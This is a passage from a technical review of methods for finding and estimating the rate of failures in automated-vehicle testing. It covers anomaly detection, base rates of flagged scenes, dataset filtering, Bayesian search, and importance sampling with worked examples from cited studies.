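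The test also can't reveal dangers that the features leave out. The collision feature covers only detected vehicles. If a child ran towards the road and the car kept its speed, the rules probably wouldn't mark the window and the detector probably wouldn't flag it, so their agreement would look like a success.

Avoiding this circularity requires labels from another source. People could label a mix of high- and low-scoring windows without knowing the scores. In a simulator, testers can use the outcome of each drive as its label. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* labelled each drive by whether it ended in a crash or off the road.

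Le and colleagues watched video of the highest-scoring windows. Their three examples are plausible hazards: fast driving on a slippery road, a short time to collision with a blurred image, and sudden braking after the car ahead changed lanes without signalling. But they don't report how many of the windows they watched were dangerous, and they didn't watch low-scoring windows for comparison. They acknowledge that their rules may miss subtle anomalies and introduce bias. The 16 windows in the top 100 that no rule marked might be false alarms, or they might be the most valuable finds, because the rules don't cover them.

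### Why most flagged scenes are harmless

Even a detector that responds to danger rather than unusualness would mostly flag harmless scenes, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 100 scenes in a million are dangerous, and a detector flags 90% of the dangerous scenes and 1% of the others. It would flag 90 dangerous scenes and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
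| All scenes | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged scenes, or 0.9%, are dangerous. Reviewing all the flagged scenes at 30 seconds each would take 84 hours. The detector is still useful, because an engineer would watch about 112 flagged scenes to find a dangerous one, instead of 10,000 random scenes.

Catching all 100 dangerous scenes would raise the share only to 1.0%, while reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.3%. A second check with the same error rates, and with errors independent of the first detector's, would leave 81 dangerous scenes and 100 harmless ones, a share of 45%. In practice, the errors are rarely independent, since both detectors may flag the same harmless scene as unusual.

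Researchers ran into this problem in the 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving. They set up roughly 20 types of alarm for events such as hard braking and sudden swerves, then had analysts check the video. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (Sudweeks, 2015) reports that the alarms went off more than 120,000 times and that about 11,500 of these were valid. The valid alarms belonged to 68 crashes, 760 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents.

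The alarm for sudden swerves produced 51 false alarms for every valid one. A single vehicle set it off about 65,000 times, and Sudweeks considers counts that high a likely sign of faulty hardware or data. After Sudweeks removed that vehicle and restricted the data to comparable cases, 10,950 alarms remained. Of these, 56 (0.5%) involved a crash or near-crash.

This alarm was the only one that detected 17% of the safety-related events, so the researchers couldn't switch it off. Sudweeks instead trained a classifier on the shape of the steering movement. It removed 42% of the false alarms, but also 19% of the near-crashes and 8% of the crashes.

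### How dataset builders select relevant scenes

Developers who collect rare scenes for training and testing therefore also filter them for relevance. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo used rules, models that interpret images and text, and human reviewers to build a public dataset of rare situations.

The rules use automatic labels for objects, maps and predicted movements. Most require an interaction with the car, not just a strange object. Examples are a cyclist who loses control nearby, debris in the car's path that could damage it, and an oncoming vehicle that cuts across its route. For one category, Google's Gemini model searches the recordings for unusual objects.

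In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted 30% of those miles, leaving about 0.03% of the original distance. The published dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each.

The 0.03% that Xu and colleagues treat as the frequency of such situations is only the share that passed both filters. They don't report how many relevant scenes the automatic filter rejected, so the true frequency could be higher. They also had Gemini rate the rarity of each scene from 0 to 100, but the instructions also covered complexity and risk, so a high rating could mean that a scene is unusual, dangerous or both.

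The dataset also includes some evidence on failure. Human raters scored possible paths for the car in each scene from 0 to 10, with 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Six driving models from other teams averaged between 7.5 and 8.0. An average can hide serious mistakes, especially since the scoring method has a minimum of 4, but the models evidently planned acceptable paths in many rare scenes.

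Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter criterion in *nuReasoning*. They took recordings that engineers had already filtered, from the self-driving car company Motional, and cut them into more than 100,000 clips. Gemini rated each clip from 1 to 10 based on the front camera. To score 5 or more, a clip had to show an unusual element that changed the ego vehicle's behaviour, for example by making it brake, yield or change lanes.

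Normal driving made up 44.3% of the scenario types Gemini assigned to the candidates. Experts checked the clips that scored at least 5 and confirmed 81.72% of them as relevant. This rate isn't comparable with Waymo's 30%, because the two teams started from different recordings and used different criteria. The final dataset contains 20,000 clips.

Even these clips are mostly not dangerous. In the final dataset, 81.3% scored 5 or 6, which means the car had to adjust but no conflict was imminent. Another 18.3% scored 7 or 8, which indicates elevated risk. Only 0.4%, about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10, the range for extremely rare hazards such as an imminent collision.

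The criterion can also exclude failures. If a car drives past a stopped school bus without slowing down, the bus has not changed the car's behaviour. Gemini is instructed to lower the score when a critical object has no influence on the car, so it could reject the clip because the car failed to react.

Nakamura and colleagues select scenes by how much better the car could have driven. At each moment, they calculate how likely the car's planning software would have been to choose each action if it had known what the other road users were about to do. Regret is the probability of the most likely action minus the probability of the action the car took, so it is between 0 and 1. In one example, with a regret of 0.56, the software wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would move off, and the car began to change lanes and crashed.

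Retraining the prediction model on the 20 scenes with the highest regret reduced a measure of collision cost from 10.8 to 3.8 in new scenes of the same kind, compared with 7.2 after retraining on 20 random scenes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were only three new scenes.

The method requires access to the planning software, so it doesn't suit black-box tests. It also measures each action against the software's own criteria for a good action. If those criteria don't include stopping for a school bus, driving past one produces no regret.

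## Can a search for failures also say how often they happen?

A search for failures can also produce a failure rate if testers know how common each scenario is in traffic. The runs of a Bayesian search have no sampling weights, but the search produces a surrogate model that makes predictions for the scenarios nobody simulated. Testers can add up these predictions, use them to decide which scenarios to draw at random, or both.

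### Adding up the predictions

If failure begins at a score of θ, a Gaussian process with predicted score μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) gives each untested scenario a chance of failure of

π(x) = Φ( (μ(x) − θ) / σ(x) ),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of p(x)π(x) over all scenarios. The sum needs no further simulation, so it can cover millions of scenarios.

Its weak point is that a tiny error in a very common scenario matters a great deal. In the four-region example, suppose only an impact above 50 km/h counts as a failure. All scenarios in C and D then fail, and the true failure rate is 0.001001. Suppose also that the model is right about B, C and D but gives scenarios in A a 0.1% chance of failing.

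| Region | Exposure p | True chance of failure | Predicted chance π | p × π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.988999 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.000989 |
| B | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 100% | 100% | 0.001 |
| D | 0.000001 | 100% | 100% | 0.000001 |

The estimate is 0.00199, about twice the true rate. A model makes this mistake if it correctly predicts an impact speed of 0 km/h in A but with a standard deviation of about 16 km/h. A search for failures does little to reduce that uncertainty, because it is unlikely to choose a scenario with a 0.1% chance of failing for its next run.

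Testers could instead count a scenario as a failure only if its predicted chance of failing is at least 50%. This removes the overestimate in A but can cause an underestimate. If a thousandth of the scenarios in A failed and the model missed them, the estimate would be 0.001001, while the true value would be 0.00199.

### Bayesian safety validation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues used the 50% cutoff and designed a search that also tests likely scenarios (*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, 2023). Their method needs only a pass or fail from each run. A Gaussian process predicts the chance of failure from these results, and in each round the program uses three acquisition functions to choose three scenarios.

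**Exploration** picks the scenario with the highest σ(x) × p(x)^(1/t), where t is the round number (the full formula also has a tuning constant). The exponent makes exposure matter less as the search goes on. If two scenarios have the same σ(x) but one is a thousand times rarer, the rarer one's score is 0.001 times the other's in round 1, 0.50 times in round 10 and 0.93 times in round 100. The search therefore starts with ordinary conditions and later spreads to rare ones.

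**Boundary refinement** looks for scenarios whose predicted chance of failure, π, is close to 50%. It starts with π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when π is 50% and 0.09 when π is 90%. It then adds a tenth of the model's uncertainty and multiplies the total by the same exposure factor.

**Failure sampling** draws a scenario at random from those the model predicts will fail, giving more weight to those with high exposure. This imitates the ideal distribution for importance sampling.

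After the last round, the program lays a 500-by-500 grid over the two parameters, marks the points where the model predicts failure, and divides their total exposure by the whole grid's. With six parameters, a grid this fine would have about 10¹⁶ points, so a tester would have to draw points at random instead. If the same scenario can end differently from run to run, the program can also make its first two choices at random. Every run then has a known probability, and the program can estimate the failure rate from a weighted average of real results.

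Moss and colleagues tested what each rule contributes on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, which together cover about 5% of the space. They gave each version 90 runs and repeated the test five times.

| Rules used | Runs that ended in failure | Error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Failure sampling only | 70.7% | 21.7% |
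| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

The version that found the most failures had six times the error of the full method, which combines all three rules. Boundary refinement alone tends to trace one failure region and miss the other. Exploration alone estimated the failure rate almost as well as the full method but found far fewer failures. The full method's main advantage here is therefore that it finds failures and estimates their rate with the same runs.

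The real application was a neural network that detects runways in camera images from a landing aircraft. The search varied the aircraft's angle of descent and distance to the runway. It found 571 failures in 999 runs, while random sampling would have found about six. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.0058 after just over 400 runs. Nobody knows the true value, so this test does not show that the estimate was correct.

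### Choosing runs to measure the accident rate

In an earlier paper, *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Feng, Feng and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to design a better random sampler. They tested a simulated car in cut-ins described by two numbers, the gap and the difference in speed, and took p(x) from 414,770 recorded cut-ins. Rounding the two numbers gave 3,420 concrete scenarios.

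The method starts from a standard model of a human driver. It sets each scenario's priority by multiplying the model's chance of crashing by the scenario's exposure, meaning how often it occurs in real driving. The 342 highest-priority scenarios form a test library. But the car under test doesn't drive like the model, so the library includes some harmless scenarios and leaves out some dangerous ones.

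The program therefore learns how the car and the model differ. It first runs 50 scenarios, about half from the library and half from outside it. It then chooses 50 more with an acquisition function that favours scenarios where a wrong prediction would add most to the variation in the final estimate. One Gaussian process predicts where the car and the model differ, and others predict by how much. This split helps with sudden jumps between safe and unsafe scenarios. Finally, the program draws new tests at random, 90% from the revised library and 10% from outside it, and weights the results.

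The last stage needed 21 tests, for a total of 121. For the same precision, the original library needed 2,090 tests, and sampling scenarios as often as they occur in traffic needed about 190,000. Over 100 repetitions, the average total was again 121 tests, with a standard deviation of 18.

The estimate comes from real runs, so a wrong model does not bias it, but it can still miss failures. Only about 27 of the 121 runs are random draws from outside the library, not counting any made in the adaptive stage. If an unexpected group of failures made up 1% of the scenarios outside the library, these draws would have about a one in four chance of including at least one of those failures.

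Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, dispensed with both the driver model and the final random stage. They add up the surrogate's predictions and choose each run to make that sum more certain. Their measure of uncertainty is

U = Σ p(x) × √( π(x) × (1 − π(x)) ).

For each candidate, the program calculates how much U would fall if the run turned out as predicted, then simulates the candidate with the largest drop.

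This rule addresses the error in region A. With a predicted chance of 0.1%, A contributes 0.0313 to U. If the model were completely unsure about region C and gave it a 50% chance, C would contribute only 0.0005. A run that removed the uncertainty about all of A would therefore reduce U about 60 times as much as one that did the same for C. The straddle rule would choose C because it ignores exposure.

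Gong and colleagues used the same recorded cut-ins and repeated their search 200 times. After 83 runs in each search, the middle 70% of their estimates were within 10% of the true accident rate, which they knew from simulating all 414,770 cut-ins. They calculate that the 2020 method took 121 runs to reach similar accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different driving models and the earlier one counted any gap below 1 m as an accident.

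They also let the program choose between an accurate simulation and a faster one with longer time steps. When the faster simulation used steps of 1 second instead of 0.2, combining the two took as much computing time as 38 accurate runs, compared with 82 for the accurate simulation alone. With steps of 5 seconds, the faster simulation alone gave an accident rate more than three times the true value, and combining the two no longer clearly saved computing time.

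### Correcting the model with real runs

An estimate made by summing a model's predictions remains wrong if the model's errors persist. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) corrects the estimate by adding the weighted average difference between the actual and predicted results of the simulated runs.

In the four-region example, suppose the program draws runs in proportion to p × π. About half of them fall in region A, where the model's predicted danger is slightly too high. Each of these runs ends safely and lowers the estimate, while runs in C and D match the prediction and leave the estimate unchanged. After 100 runs, the corrected estimate would average 0.001001, with a standard error of about 10%. Random sampling as in traffic would need about 100,000 runs for the same precision. Renganathan and Booth apply the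 same kind of correction to yes-or-no predictions instead of chances.

The correction works well for false alarms because the program often draws scenarios that the model predicts to be dangerous. It works less well for missed failures, which the program rarely draws. Renganathan and Booth therefore draw a slowly shrinking share of the runs directly from p(x), and prove that the estimate approaches the true rate as the number of runs grows. This proof is less reassuring when the number of runs is limited. If 50 of 500 runs came from p(x), they would have only a 5% chance of hitting a missed failure region with an exposure of 0.001.

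One of their tests used a mathematical function with two inputs and four separate failure regions. The five seed runs missed three of the regions, but the method found all four within 45 runs. When they raised the failure threshold so that the true failure probability was 0.000091, the estimate settled after about 200 runs. However, all inputs in this test were equally likely, so draws from p(x) covered the space evenly. In traffic, most such draws would be ordinary driving. Their other tests did not involve driving either. They used a second mathematical function and two mechanical engineering problems, a cantilever beam and a twisted shaft.

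*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* combined a Gaussian process with importance sampling in a car-following test, where the true failure probability was 0.00845. The estimate's error shrank roughly in proportion to the number of tests, so ten times as many tests would cut it to about a tenth, compared with about a third under ordinary random sampling. In a second test, on a quadrotor drone, the failure region learned by the Gaussian process left out some real failures.

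Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, correct the result after the tests. Suppose the weighted tests give a crash rate of 0.0012, and a second quantity, whose true average is known to be 0.0010, averages 0.0011 in the same tests. The sampled tests were evidently a little too dangerous, so the corrected crash rate is 0.0012 − 0.0001 = 0.0011. They build the second quantity from the sampling distributions of several driver models, using only the moments when another vehicle's behaviour is critical. In simulated overtaking with many variables, this reduced the number of tests needed by about a factor of ten.

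### Drives with hundreds of random events

The Gaussian process methods described so far choose only values that the tester sets before a run starts, such as the gap at a cut-in, and don't steer random events during the run. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) also steer these events, without a surrogate model. In their driving test, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. At each of 100 time steps, five random numbers change the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed, making 500 random numbers per run.

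A neural network takes the current situation as input and outputs the distribution from which the next five numbers are drawn. It learns to make dangerous movements and measurement errors more common when they matter. The weight of a run is the product of 100 ratios, one per step, each of which is the probability of that step's numbers in reality divided by their probability under the network. If every ratio were 0.9, the run's weight would be only about 0.00003.

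The true failure probability was 0.000059, so 50,000 random runs would contain about three failures. With that many runs, the method underestimated the probability by 2% on average over ten trials. The cross-entropy method, which uses the same distribution in every situation, underestimated it by 22%.

In a simpler test, a controller balanced a pendulum that could fall to the left or the right, and the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates of how often the pendulum would fall were 54% too low, yet they varied little across the ten trials. Similar results from repeated trials therefore do not show that the method has found every way to fail.

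### Newer methods that stop short of a rate

*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines search and evaluation in one method, but it measures the share of the scenario space that is hazardous, not how often hazardous scenarios occur. The program repeatedly divides the space into smaller parts and concentrates on those that contain both safe and hazardous scenarios. In a cut-in with three parameters, it stopped after 2,750 runs, about a tenth of the 27,000 in the reference grid. It then drew a box around the hazardous scenarios. In the two scenarios farthest apart in the box, the hazard arose because the car braked only when the other vehicle had almost finished changing lanes.

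The program can determine when to stop, which most searches can't do. It trains a second model on some of the runs and checks that model's predictions on the rest. It stops once the check runs cover at least 80% of the cells in a grid and the model's accuracy score reaches 0.9. This gives a tester some evidence that the search has covered the space.

Like other volume-based measures, the share of hazardous scenarios does not account for exposure, so it is not an accident rate. A tester could get a rate by weighting the same predictions by p(x), but the error in region A could then reappear.

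*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests an easier-to-test substitute many times and the real system only a few times, then learns how the two differ and uses that correction to find failures. In driving and robotics tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. It favours realistic scenarios and aims to find likely and varied failures, not to calculate their total probability.

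### When exposure is poorly known

All the methods that produce a rate take p(x) as given.

| Method | Basis of the estimate | Assumed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Moss and colleagues, runway detector | Model predictions | Bell curves chosen for angle and distance |
| Feng and colleagues | Weighted real runs | Frequencies in 414,770 recorded cut-ins |
| Gong and colleagues | Model predictions | The same recorded cut-ins |
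| Delecki and colleagues | Weighted real runs | A known distribution for the random events at each step |
| Renganathan and Booth | Predictions corrected by real runs | A known distribution from which the program can draw |

Errors in p(x) carry over directly to the estimated failure rate. If a failure region is three times as common as assumed, its contribution to the rate is a third of what it should be. Running more simulations won't reveal this, and neither will the standard error, which only measures the variation between series of tests that use the same p(x).

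*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that estimates of very small crash probabilities remain noisy even with extremely large datasets. Estimates of exposure are noisy too when the exposure is very small. A type of cut-in with an exposure of one in 100,000 would appear about four times in 414,770 recordings, which gives a relative standard error of about 49%. One with an exposure of one in a million would have a 66% chance of not appearing. If it didn't appear and testers used the raw frequencies, they would estimate its exposure as zero, and it would add nothing to the estimated accident rate even if the car crashed every time.

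Fitting a smooth curve to the data avoids an estimate of zero but makes the result depend on the shape of the curve. Moss and colleagues warn that their failure probability depends largely on the chosen distribution. They assumed that the angle of descent has a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the detector failed whenever the angle was above 4.5 degrees. These same failures would have a probability of 0.13% with their standard deviation, but 0.62% if the true standard deviation were 0.6.

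Testers can at least measure this sensitivity without running the simulator again. A scenario's outcome doesn't depend on how often it occurs in traffic, so they can recalculate the sum with several plausible versions of p(x). If the results differ widely, testers need more traffic data rather than more simulations. The recalculation is less reliable if a new version of p(x) gives much more weight to scenarios that the search rarely tested.

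Even a precise failure rate usually covers only one kind of situation. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that studies of failure rates typically focus on particular logical scenarios, not the whole operational design domain. Calculating an overall crash rate per kilometre requires multiplying the crash rate per cut-in by the number of cut-ins per kilometre, then adding the corresponding rates for all other scenarios. The total omits crashes in any logical scenario that nobody has listed.

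### From an unusual scene to a failure rate

Anomaly detection could help fill the gaps in that list. It would suggest new logical scenarios, Bayesian optimisation would search them for failures, and weighted sampling would estimate how often the failures happen.

Suppose a detector finds three vans reversing along a motorway exit in a million kilometres of recordings. The testers turn these encounters into a logical scenario and search it for crashes. They then draw scenarios at random, with more draws near the combinations that led to a crash, and weight the results to correct for this. If the weighted crash rate is 2% of encounters with a reversing van, the estimated rate is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 crashes per million kilometres, or one in about 17 million kilometres.

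Most of the uncertainty comes from having only three vans. With a count of three, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Even if the 2% were exact, the crash rate could be anywhere from one in 6 million kilometres to one in 80 million. Three vans also give little information about how reversing speeds are distributed, so the testers would have to use expert judgement or data from similar situations.

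Finding the vans with an anomaly detector adds two further errors. The detector is more likely to flag a van that reverses fast or close to other cars, so the flagged examples make the extreme versions look more common than they are. It also misses some vans. To estimate exposure, the testers should search all the recordings with a simple rule, such as any vehicle moving against the direction of its lane. They should also count the vans in new recordings, since they noticed this scenario only because it happened to occur in the old ones.

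None of these studies combines all three steps. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing research that involved practitioners, describes the closest method. This method learns the distribution of scenarios from real driving, simulates them, gives each a risk score and estimates the failure probability. The review mentions no anomaly detector in the method, which uses subset simulation instead of Bayesian optimisation.

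Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into a series of more common events. For example, if a tenth of cut-ins bring the cars within 5 m, a tenth of those bring them within 2 m, and a tenth of those end in a collision, the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. At each stage, the program makes small random changes to the most dangerous scenarios found so far, so it doesn't rely on a collision turning up by chance. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already use similar techniques, and that scenarios with many parameters are a key limitation.
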